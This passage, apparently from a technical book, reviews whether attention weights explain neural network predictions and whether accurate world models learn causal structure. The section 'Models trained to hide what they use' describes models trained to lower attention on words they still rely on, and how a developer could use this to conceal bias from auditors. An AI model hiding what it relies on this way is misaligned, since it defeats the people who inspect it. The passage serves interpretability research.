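| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
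|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.40 means that the two rankings agree on about 70 per cent of word pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation is modest, and for baseball and hockey it almost disappears. It was much higher with the simple encoder on every task in the table. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM weakens the correlation, because each of its hidden states may contain information from any word in the text, while the attention map labels it with only one.

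Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking could lower τ even if attention identified the important words correctly. Jain and Wallace accept that this is possible, but on nearly every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated much better with each other than either did with attention, and the irrelevant words should have lowered that correlation too.

To test the second requirement, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often small, even when most of the original weight was on one word.

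They then searched for adversarial attention distributions, which are weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones but still give nearly the same prediction. For classification, they allowed the prediction to change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that place their weight on entirely different words. For many texts, they found alternatives close to that maximum.

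Jain and Wallace give the example of a review that calls a film a "waste of time". The model gave it a clearly negative score of 0.01 and put a lot of attention on "waste". The adversarial weights moved the attention to words such as "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. They conclude that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

For patients whom the model classified as diabetic, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, as Jain and Wallace required of an explanation. They think this is because the prediction relied on a few words in the discharge summary that are strong evidence of diabetes. The result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of judging faithfulness by degree, since the same model passed the test for these patients but failed it for those it classified as not diabetic.

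Alternative attention weights were so easy to find because, as Brunner and colleagues proved, different weights can give the same output. In a two-class task, the final layer reduces each hidden state to a single number, and the weights affect the prediction only through the weighted average of these numbers. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so its weights can vary in 177 independent directions without changing the prediction.

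### How many items it takes to change a decision

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the less demanding claim that the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, without considering the original words. Their models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the number of stars in a review, with five or ten classes. Some models attended to all the words of a text at once, while others attended to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences.

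In "Is Attention Interpretable?" (2019), Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the final layer again. Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item, as one would expect if attention weights reflect importance. But in the vast majority of cases, removing it didn't change the model's decision. Redundancy is probably part of the reason, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

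Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another, starting with the largest weight, until the decision changed. If the weights rank importance correctly, this should take few removals. They compared this order with a random order and with a gradient-based order, which started with the items whose weights had the strongest effect on the decision.

Removing items in order of attention often changed the decision with fewer removals than removing them in random order, but ordering them by gradient worked better. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. For some models and orders, the decision on the median text changed only after all or nearly all of its items were removed. Even a correct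 ranking would explain little if it took hundreds of words to account for one decision.

The encoder made a large difference here too. In models without one, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. In a model of Amazon reviews that attended directly to the word vectors, at most 12.4 per cent of the texts had to lose more than half their words before the decision changed, whatever the order of removal. The trouble with attention therefore seems to come largely from the encoder mixing information between words before attention is applied. Slots in the later layers of a transformer have also been mixed, so this part of the result probably applies to world models.

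Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to reduce the mixing. Training a classifier does not reward it for preserving information about individual words, so they added objectives that do. One penalises the network for moving a word's hidden state far from its original vector, and another trains it to fill in masked words as well as classify the text. They report that such changes make attention more credible as a faithful explanation. However, their definition of faithfulness relies on a human reader's judgement of which words are relevant, so it includes the plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to exclude.

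### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations with other measures but reject the argument from adversarial weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with a component learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and searched for new weights separately for each text, but they never showed that any trained model would compute those weights. The search's success is unsurprising, since it had 179 weights to adjust and only one output to match.

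Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and applied them to LSTM classifiers. They reported F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines the share of detected cases that are correct with the share of real cases that are detected.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether the tasks need attention at all, using a model that gives every word the same weight. On two news tasks, these uniform weights scored 0.960 and 0.934, compared with 0.964 and 0.942 for learned weights. Shuffling the weights can hardly matter if the model doesn't need them, so these tasks reveal little. On diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 with learned weights to 0.706 with uniform ones, so attention helped there. The researchers dropped the news tasks and kept the other four.

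Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting parameters, to see how much attention normally varies. The weights were quite stable on the short sentences in SST but varied a lot between models on texts about patients without diabetes. Finding adversarial weights very different from the originals is less impressive on those texts, since ordinary retraining also changes the weights.

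The third test put frozen attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If attention weights are arbitrary, they shouldn't help this network.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
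| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were better than the ones the simpler network learned for itself on all four tasks, so they clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversarial weights did badly on three tasks. (On anaemia, the adversary had stayed closer to the original weights.)

Those adversarial weights came from the fourth test, which trained a complete model to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. For each text, the training minimised

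distance(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ is a prediction, α is a set of attention weights, a is the adversary, b is the original model, KL measures how far the adversary's weights are from the original ones, and λ sets how much the training rewards that difference. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to find one set of network parameters that works across all the texts.

It was harder to find extreme alternatives this way, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call the earlier result a considerable exaggeration. But on all four tasks, some adversary still matched the original F1 score with an average divergence of at least 0.4. On IMDb, one reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, and still scored 0.905. Diabetes was the only task where high divergence lowered the score much, to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should give pause to anyone looking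 for one true, faithful interpretation in attention.

The test with frozen weights also supports less than it first seems to. It shows that the LSTM attends to words that help predict the label in the data, but not whether the LSTM itself relied on those words. The adversarial LSTM suggests a reason for doubt, because it made good predictions even though its attention weights were poor guides for the simpler network. Its hidden states must have carried the useful information to the words it attended to, so an attention map of that model would mislead a reader about where the information came from.

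Tutek and Šnajder criticise the fourth test for a different reason. The adversary has to copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so similar attention. The test may therefore underestimate how many different attention patterns could support an accurate classifier.

### Whether a second explanation refutes the first

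In the most important part of their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter make the philosophical point that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", meaning that attention can provide one explanation even if others exist.

The model computed a large weight for "waste" in the film review, and that remains true even though other weights would give the same score. Similarly, if a commuter takes the bus to work, the bus carried her there even if the tram would have arrived at the same time.

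In Jain and Wallace's experiment, the model's score is 0.01 whether the weight falls on "waste" or on "was", so attending to one word rather than the other made no difference to the score. Similarly, if a woman took the bus and arrived at nine, and the tram would also have got her there at nine, taking the bus rather than the tram made no difference to when she arrived. She still took the bus, and the original attention map can still be accurate. The reply to Jain and Wallace therefore succeeds against the conclusion that the map is false, but it does not establish that the map shows what made a difference to the prediction.

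Reading attention as causal influence requires the second kind of claim, because an edge from ball B to ball A is supposed to mean that the prediction for A would change if something about B changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that if a model can produce the same prediction with several very different sets of weights, then attention doesn't show how its inputs lead to its outputs, under the stricter definition of explanation that Jain and Wallace had in mind. They also note that some people only want a plausible account from an explanation, and for that purpose the existence of alternative weights is no objection.

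The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Raw attention weights contain information about which words are useful, but they aren't enough on their own to establish that the model depends on those words.

### Models trained to hide what they use

The adversarial models discussed so far only had to produce different attention weights. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to hide their use of certain words. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe the method as lowering the attention on a chosen set of "impermissible" words while the model demonstrably continues to use them. Tutek and Šnajder add that the models keep their accuracy, and conclude that a developer could conceal a model's reliance on a bias in the data.

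This result should worry an auditor more than Jain and Wallace's, since the low weights come from a working model rather than from a separate search for each text. It also shows that a small weight doesn't prove the model ignores something. A world model could presumably learn to do the same by passing information about ball B to A through ball C's token, so that the last attention map shows no edge from B to A.

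In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran human studies on how much attention maps increase people's trust in a model and reliance on it. They studied only tasks where attention correlates well with measures of feature importance, and still concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, such a study tests usefulness, so it can't show whether the maps were faithful.

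### The case for saliency methods

Researchers in the dispute mostly wanted to know which input words mattered for a prediction. Bastings and Filippova question why anyone would use attention for this, since saliency methods are designed for it. These methods follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle. Jain and Wallace even used gradients as a standard for judging attention, which raises the question of why they wouldn't just use the gradients.

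Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which the gradient measures, from saliency, which is how much the actual input contributed to this output. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a simple measure of saliency. In the example with three balls, if we treat the value vectors as the inputs and hold the attention weights fixed, this product is each ball's contribution.

Gradients can miss an input's contribution when the output has stopped responding to it. Suppose an output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, although setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, here 0, to the actual input. The gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the input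 of 2 gives 1, the correct contribution.

Other saliency methods ablate the input, and Bastings and Filippova admit that this can give the model inputs unlike its training data. Some saliency methods have proved unreliable, and scores for single words can't show how the words interact. Bastings and Filippova also think it is reasonable to study what attention heads do, as long as nobody assumes that the weights measure importance.

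Bastings and Filippova's argument is convincing for someone who wants to know which inputs a model depends on, but text classifiers may not have been the right models for settling the dispute. They cite evidence that uniform attention substantially degrades a translation model, while random attention hardly affects text classification. A transformer that gives each object its own token passes information between objects through attention, so, like a translation model, it presumably needs attention whenever objects interact. That doesn't make attention weights measures of importance, however. Even for translation, they report that saliency methods matched words between languages better than attention did.

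### Whether anyone can intervene on attention alone

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why attention is not explanation*, offer a more radical argument. According to Bastings and Filippova, they hold that attention cannot be an explanation at all on a causal definition of explanation. Their reasoning, as summarised there, can be set out as follows:

1. An explanation of a prediction has to be a causal explanation.
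2. A causal explanation presupposes a possible surgical intervention, which alters the supposed cause and leaves everything else as it was.
3. In a deep neural network, nobody can alter attention while keeping all the other variables the same.
4. Therefore, attention does not explain the prediction.

The first premise is a choice of definition, and people who only want a plausible account can reject it. But it suits anyone who hopes to infer causal edges from attention, so we can accept it here. The second premise is close to the usual definition of an intervention.

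The third premise is the weak one. If "all the other variables" includes the ones that attention affects, the premise is true but would rule out every causal explanation. Nobody can flip a light switch while keeping the light the same, yet the switch is still a cause. A surgical intervention has to leave the variable's own causes and any other routes to the outcome unchanged, while letting the variable's effects happen.

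On this reading, researchers can and do intervene on attention. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights and kept the hidden states fixed, so only the weights changed in the input to the final layer. In a transformer, a researcher can overwrite one head's weights and let the later layers run normally. Attention knockout blocks chosen connections in chosen layers. The token representations in later layers will change, and the later attention weights may too, but these changes are effects of the intervention. A researcher who wants to exclude changes in the later weights can restore their values from the normal run.

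Part of the third premise still holds, because the weights in one row have to add up to 1. In the example with three balls, the output was 0.79. If we move 0.30 of the weight from B to A, the output rises to 1.66, but if we move it from B to C, the output falls to 0.76. The effect of lowering A's attention to B therefore depends on where the weight goes, and an experimenter has to specify this. The claim is less simple as a result, but still meaningful.

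Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about detached weights also applies here. An intervention may use weights that the network would never compute, in which case we may learn little from the result about how the network normally behaves. Changing the attention to a word's hidden state is also not the same as changing the word, because the hidden state may contain information from other words. So an experiment can show how attention affects a prediction without showing which input was responsible.

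### Tests on current models

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention in a language model told not to use a particular word. When the model was most strongly inclined to use the word anyway, average attention to the word inside the instruction was 0.011 in cases where the model used it and 0.012 in cases where it didn't. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These averages don't support the idea that the model fails because it overlooks the "not", though they cover many heads and could hide a difference in a few of them. A direct test would have to change the attention and measure the effect.

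Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this in four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They studied function tokens, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which might help a model carry information across a sentence. If attention to these tokens is what helps, more attention to them should help more.

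They added a constant to the attention scores of all function tokens, in every layer and head. They checked that the attention had moved, which earlier studies often couldn't do. At the highest setting, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24 per cent. In OPT-1.3B, it rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

The intervention didn't consistently help the models. It had no significant effect on GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model. It seemed to harm the larger LLaMA model, by up to 5.03 percentage points on the study's measure of degradation over distance, but that result comes from only two random seeds. It helped OPT-1.3B by up to 2.82 points at short distances and harmed it by up to 1.53 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero.

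Adding a comma at a clause boundary hurt predictions less than adding random words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for the random words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help through what their hidden states contain, not through how much attention they receive. However, the commas and the random words went into different positions, which may explain part of the difference.

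The null results are good evidence against the idea that average attention to a kind of token measures its importance. They are weaker evidence about any particular connection, because the intervention adds the same constant everywhere. A few heads might use function tokens for something important, while the extra attention in the other heads cancels out any benefit. The researchers also confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but some of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

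Their last experiment seems to me less helpful to their case than they suggest.

OPT-1.3B retrieved a fact from 80 tokens back 84.0 per cent of the time, against 58.5 per cent for the smaller LLaMA model. Dangal and Shakya say this is the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict. But LLaMA's attention had declined more by that distance (89.7 per cent, against 81.7 per cent for OPT), so its lower retrieval rate fits the prediction. Better evidence against the prediction is that both models retrieved facts more often as the distance grew and attention fell, although the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

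*Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Before answering, the models generate a series of latent tokens, which are vectors that don't correspond to words. Researchers had often assumed that these tokens store visual evidence. With two of the three training methods, the models' attention was concentrated on fewer parts of the image while generating these tokens than while generating the answer, a pattern that resembled close inspection.

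Transplanting this concentrated attention had an effect, so attention is sometimes causal. But the transplanted pattern was not reliably better than attention concentrated just as strongly on random parts of the image. The effect is therefore not good evidence that the particular places the model attended to mattered.

The latent tokens also show that a model can attend closely to something and make little use of the information it gets. Guo and colleagues replaced the contents of these tokens with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors, and average accuracy changed by at most 0.027. An attention map of the latent tokens would still have highlighted parts of the image.

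The two interventions are compatible because they changed different things in different models. Together they suggest a control for testing an attention edge in a world model. If transplanting A's attention to ball B improves the prediction for A, the researcher should also concentrate A's attention equally strongly on a randomly chosen ball. If that improves the prediction just as much, the first improvement is no evidence for an edge from B.

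## Predictive dependence and causal influence

Suppose an attention edge from ball B to ball A passes that control, and replacing B's token also changes the prediction for A. The model then depends on B, but we still don't know whether B helps predict A in the recordings or whether B affects A on the table.

### Two definitions

Let y be the later state of one object, x the present state of another, and z everything else in the record up to the present. There is predictive dependence of y on x if

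p(y | x, z) ≠ p(y | z)

for some values of x and z that occur in the data. In other words, someone who already has z can still improve a forecast of y by learning x. There is causal influence of x on y if

p(y | do(x = a)) ≠ p(y | do(x = b))

for some values a and b. An arrow in a causal graph makes the narrower claim that x still matters when we also hold the other variables fixed by intervention. If the cue ball hits A and A then hits B, the cue ball influences B, but only through A.

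We can estimate both sides of the first inequality by counting, given enough recordings, but the second requires a causal graph. The graph lets us write the joint distribution as a product of factors p(variable | its parents), one for each variable. To calculate the effect of do(x = a), we delete the factor for x and set x to a in the others. Different graphs divide the same distribution into different factors, so deleting the factor for x can give different answers depending on the graph.

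### One distribution, several graphs

Suppose two coins, X and Y, each show heads half the time and match 80 per cent of the time. Someone could toss X and have a machine turn Y to match it with a probability of 0.8, or toss Y and have the machine turn X the same way. Alternatively, X could always copy a hidden third coin, which Y copies with a probability of 0.8. All three mechanisms produce two heads 40 per cent of the time, two tails 40 per cent, and each mixed result 10 per cent.

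| Mechanism | P(Y heads, given X heads) | P(Y heads, given do(X = heads)) |
|---|---|---|
| X affects Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y affects X | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A hidden coin affects both | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The average loss of a network that predicts Y from X depends only on the network's outputs and on how often each combination of coins occurs, so any given network has the same loss under all three mechanisms. The best network assigns a probability of 0.8 to a match, for an average log loss of about 0.50. More data or a bigger network could bring the loss closer to 0.50 but couldn't show which mechanism produced the coins.

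World models predict later states from earlier ones, so the order of events can rule out some causal explanations. If X comes before Y, then Y can't affect X. But X may still predict Y without affecting it, because an unobserved earlier event, such as a coin flip, could affect both.

The coins are a typical case. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Assumptions about the mechanisms can sometimes provide the missing information, but the prediction loss cannot supply those assumptions.

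In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny transformers on data with this kind of ambiguity. The data consisted of shuffled triples of symbols, in which one symbol gave the value of a parent variable and the other two gave the values of its children. Each child matched the parent with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The models learned these dependencies well. Once the parent had appeared, changing one child hardly affected the prediction for the other, as it should. Changing the parent shifted the prediction by 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the correct average of 0.60.

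The same triples could also come from a chain in which the first child affects the parent and the parent affects the second child. If each child matches the parent with probability 0.8, the two children agree 68 per cent of the time in either case (0.8² + 0.2²). Setting the first child to "plus" would give the second a 68 per cent chance of being "plus" in the chain, but only 50 per cent if the parent is a common cause.

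Mohammadpour and Franke accept that the parent's precise causal role can't be recovered in their setup, and they distinguish causality within the model from causality in the process that generated the data. When they altered the model's internal belief about the parent, its predictions for the parent and the unseen child changed together, as Bayes' rule requires. This is good evidence of how the model computes its predictions, but not of which graph generated the triples.

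The attention maps were even less informative. Only one of the two attention layers in each model was useful, and its pattern depended on the tokens' positions, regardless of which token was the parent. The vectors that represented the symbols encoded which token was the parent.

### A hidden driver

A hidden common cause matters most for world models, because time order doesn't exclude it. Suppose U is a fresh random number at every step, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and

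X(t) = U(t − 1) + noise

Y(t + 1) = U(t − 1) + noise

where the two noises are independent and each has a variance of 0.25. U could be the wind in the earlier sailing example, with X and Y as the tilts of the two boats. Nobody records U.

Without X, the best forecast of Y(t + 1) is 0, with an error variance of 1.25. Earlier values of Y don't help, since each comes from a different value of U. But X(t) contains the same U as Y(t + 1), so it does help. A forecast of b times X(t) has an error variance of

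1.25 − 2b + 1.25b²

which is lowest at b = 0.8, the covariance of X and Y (1) divided by the variance of X (1.25). The forecast 0.8 X(t) cuts the error variance from 1.25 to 0.45. If all the quantities are normally distributed, no other forecast from the recorded variables does better.

Setting X doesn't change the equation for Y, so Y(t + 1) still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.25. If someone sets X to 2, the forecast for Y rises to 1.6, but Y's mean stays at 0. If someone sets X to random values with its usual variance, the forecast's mean squared error is 1.25 + 0.8² × 1.25, or 2.05. Ignoring X and always forecasting 0 would reduce the error to 1.25.

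Now suppose the forecaster has one attention head and two tokens, one for X(t) and one for Y(t). When it updates Y's token, it gives a weight of w to X and 1 − w to Y. If the two value vectors are single numbers, cX(t) and dY(t), the head's output is

w c X(t) + (1 − w) d Y(t)

To minimise the error, training has to bring wc to 0.8 and (1 − w)d to 0. If c is 1, the best attention weight on X is exactly 0.8. Other values of c allow other weights, but the weight can't be zero, because the error variance would then be at least 1.25. (The residual connection only carries Y(t), which doesn't help.)

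With c at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, we would therefore draw an attention edge from X to Y, even though X has no influence on Y. Better training would only make this edge more likely to appear. A penalty on the number of edges would remove it only if the penalty outweighed the reduction of 0.80 in the error variance.

Recording U accurately removes the problem. The best forecast is then U(t − 1), with error variance 0.25, and X adds nothing. But suppose we have only a wind gauge, S, whose reading is U plus noise with variance 0.25. S and X are equally good measurements of the wind, and the best forecast is 0.44 S + 0.44 X, with error variance 0.36. So the forecaster should still use the first boat, even though the record includes a measurement of the common cause.

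### Sensors, selection and thermostats

The wind gauge also shows how redundant sensors can hide predictive dependence. Removing either S or X raises the error variance only from 0.36 to 0.45, but removing both raises it to 1.25. If S and X were exact copies of U, removing one would make no difference, even though together they would provide everything the forecaster could learn about the wind. A model could then attend to either one, or to both, with the same loss.

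A sensor reading is an effect of the thing it measures, and a forecaster often has to infer a cause from its effects. Suppose a world model receives images of a car's speedometer but has no other record of the car's speed. It should use the needle's position to predict where the car will be next. Moving the needle by hand would change that prediction without changing the car's speed.

Predictive dependence can also arise without a common cause, if someone selects recordings based on what happens in them. Suppose a snooker player takes two shots. Each has an even chance of going in, regardless of the other. An archive keeps the video only if at least one shot goes in. In the archived videos, the second shot always goes in after a miss, but only half the time after a success. A model trained on the archive should therefore use the first shot to predict the second, and its predictions would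 hold for new videos from the same archive. But missing the first shot on purpose wouldn't make the second more likely to go in.

A thermostat, by contrast, hides a real influence. Suppose a room's deviation from its target temperature is O + H + noise, where O is the effect of the weather and H is the effect of the heating and cooling. O has a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. A perfect thermostat makes H equal to −O, so only the noise remains, and the room's temperature is unrelated to either O or H in the data. Including O in the forecast doesn't reveal the influence of H, because each value of O comes with only one value of H. But if we disconnected the thermostat and raised H by one degree, the room would be one degree warmer.

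If the thermostat has a random error with a variance of 0.01, the influence becomes detectable in principle. A forecaster with both O and H can lower its error variance from 0.26 to 0.25. This improvement is so small that a network might well not learn it.

Many causal discovery methods rule out exact cancellation with the "faithfulness assumption" (unrelated to faithful explanations). This is reasonable when nothing in the system keeps a variable constant, since exact cancellation would then be very unlikely. It is much less reasonable for thermostats or balancing robots, which people design to cancel disturbances.

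### When the expert knows more than the record

A planner needs to know the effect of do(action), but the recordings often show actions that a person chose for a reason. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of the problem. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

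Let θ be the location of the prize and a the box that someone opens. Then

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½

The first formula uses P(θ | a) because the expert knows where the prize is, so the expert's choice is evidence of its location. The second uses P(θ) because a choice made without that knowledge gives no information about the location. A world model trained on the log would have no error on it, but would predict a prize in whichever box the planner considered. A planner that relied on the model would therefore find a frog half the time.

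Ortega and colleagues point out that we need to know the causal structure to choose between the formulas. If opening a box caused the prize to be there, the log would look the same, but P(prize | do(a)) would be 1. Their main concern is a model that generates its own actions and then treats them as evidence about the world. They distinguish this from confounding in the recorded data, but the calculation is the same for a planner that uses a world model trained on the expert's log.

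In this example, conditioning on the action and intervening on it would give the same prediction if the log included the location of the prize. They would also agree if the boxes in the log had been opened at random, since only half of the opened boxes would then contain prizes. However, random actions would reveal only their own effects. A robot that moved its arm at random would not learn from this whether one sailing boat affects another.

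Imitation learning makes the same kind of error easy to observe, because researchers can let a network act for itself after it has learned to copy an expert's actions. In an example from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), two identical networks learn to drive from images. One network's images show the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes, and the other's have the dashboard masked. Both imitate the recorded driver well, but the network that sees the dashboard learns to brake only when the light is on. It drives badly on the road because it uses an effect of braking as if it were the cause.

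de Haan and colleagues tested this idea by printing the previous action on the screen in Atari games. In Pong, the network that could see the previous action had a lower error on held-out recordings of the expert, but it scored worse when it played the game. They also cite an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 on held-out recordings, against 0.989 for one that didn't. But it drove only about half as far and had 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38.

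The Atari experiments are better evidence than the driving ones because the researchers added one specific clue that should have been useless for playing, whereas a driving network could have had trouble with the car's history for other reasons. Still, in both cases the network with the lower held-out error performed worse at the task, so held-out error would have been a bad way to choose the inputs.

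The researchers therefore used interventions to choose which inputs the network should use. They trained a single network that could work with any of the 2ⁿ subsets of its n inputs. They then asked the expert what to do in states where the subsets led to different actions, or let the network act with different subsets and compared its rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead varied the starting state of two simulated control tasks to find out which inputs to mask. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no interaction with the environment during training, but it assumes that the previous action is the misleading clue.

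### Causal parents and the Markov blanket

The best set of variables for predicting Y is often larger than the set of Y's causes. Y's Markov blanket is the smallest set of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting Y. If the record includes every common cause and no influences cancel out, the blanket consists of Y's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

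Suppose we want to know whether a lamp with an unreliable bulb is on. The switch is a parent of the lamp's state, and the brightness of the room is a child. Daylight is another parent of the brightness, so it belongs to the lamp's Markov blanket too. A bright room is weaker evidence that the lamp is on if the sun is shining, so daylight helps us predict the lamp's state even though opening the curtains doesn't change it.

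The blanket is simpler for forecasting, because the effects of Y(t + 1) haven't happened yet. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects, given its parents. So if the record includes all the parents and nothing acts within a single time step, a forecaster needs only the parents. But in the hidden-driver example the record leaves out U, so X(t) is the only recorded variable that helps to predict Y(t + 1), even though it isn't a parent.

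In *Causal Local States*, Braun, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) found that the set of variables used to predict a variable can differ in practice from the set that directly influences it, even when the record includes every variable. They simulated a chaotic system of 40 variables in a ring, in which the equation for each variable contains three others. For each variable, their method looked for a small set of other variables that gave a near-optimal forecast. In ten runs, it always found all three variables in the equation, but the average set had 8.25 members. Most of the extra members were close neighbours on the ring.

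The forecasts stayed accurate for an average of 5.31 Lyapunov times, compared with 5.18 for a model that used only the true parents. (A Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.) The difference is much smaller than the variation in each figure, about 0.65, so forecast accuracy gave no reason to prefer the true graph.

Braun and colleagues suggest that neighbours carry extra information about a variable's future, although mild overfitting might explain some of the additional links. Influences might also pass through several variables between recorded moments, in which case some of the additional links would represent indirect influences and wouldn't be entirely wrong.

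They also point out that causal-discovery methods try to remove links that come from hidden common causes, although those links may help with forecasting. The first sailing boat is an example.

### Must an accurate predictor learn causes?

A model can predict well without having learned what causes what. Its predictions will eventually fail if they rely on coincidences that disappear in new recordings, but not if they rely on a stable link like the one between X and Y in the hidden-driver example.

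Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have learned a causal model if it meets a much stronger condition than accuracy. The agent makes a decision and receives a reward that depends on its environment. Its regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best achievable. The condition is that the agent has low regret under a sufficiently large set of interventions on the environment, when it is told which intervention to expect. We can then reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions.

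We can illustrate the idea with the two coins. An agent bets on Y without seeing either coin. We tell it that someone will set X to heads with probability q, and will otherwise set Y to tails. The probability that Y shows heads is then

q × P(Y heads | do(X = heads))

and the agent should bet on heads if this is above one half. If X affects Y, the agent should start betting on heads when q passes 0.625. If a hidden coin affects both, the probability never exceeds one half, so the agent should never prefer heads. By changing q and watching the bets, we can tell the two mechanisms apart. An agent that bets well in every case must therefore have some information that distinguishes them. The general proof likewise looks for the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes.

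When the agent's regret is zero, the reconstructed model is exact. When regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones in which a variable's effects don't change the expected reward.

The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that low error on a set of recordings is enough to show that an agent has learned a causal model. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. The theorem implies that no training method could make an agent robust to all these interventions using such data alone. For example, the forecast 0.8 X(t) is optimal on the recordings but worse than useless once someone starts setting X.

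The result has two further limits when applied to world models. It covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, so it doesn't directly cover a robot that moves objects, although the researchers expect they could extend it. It also shows only that the agent's decisions contain the causal information, so even a perfectly robust agent might have attention weights that look nothing like the causal graph.

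*General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. It also proves that an optimal myopic agent, which considers only immediate results, doesn't need to learn how its actions change the environment's state. Good performance at a narrow task is therefore weak evidence about what an agent has learned.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a very accurate predictor had learned the law behind its data. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions explained over 99.99 per cent of the variance in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to the two masses and inversely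 proportional to the square of the distance.

The force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described them in each of five samples of solar systems and found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one of the masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

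That comparison is a little unfair because a planet's orbit reveals very little about the planet's mass, so the transformer may have lacked information about mass that the other model received. But missing masses don't easily explain why three of the five formulas left out distance. The transformer had detailed information about distance and apparently didn't use it consistently when predicting forces.

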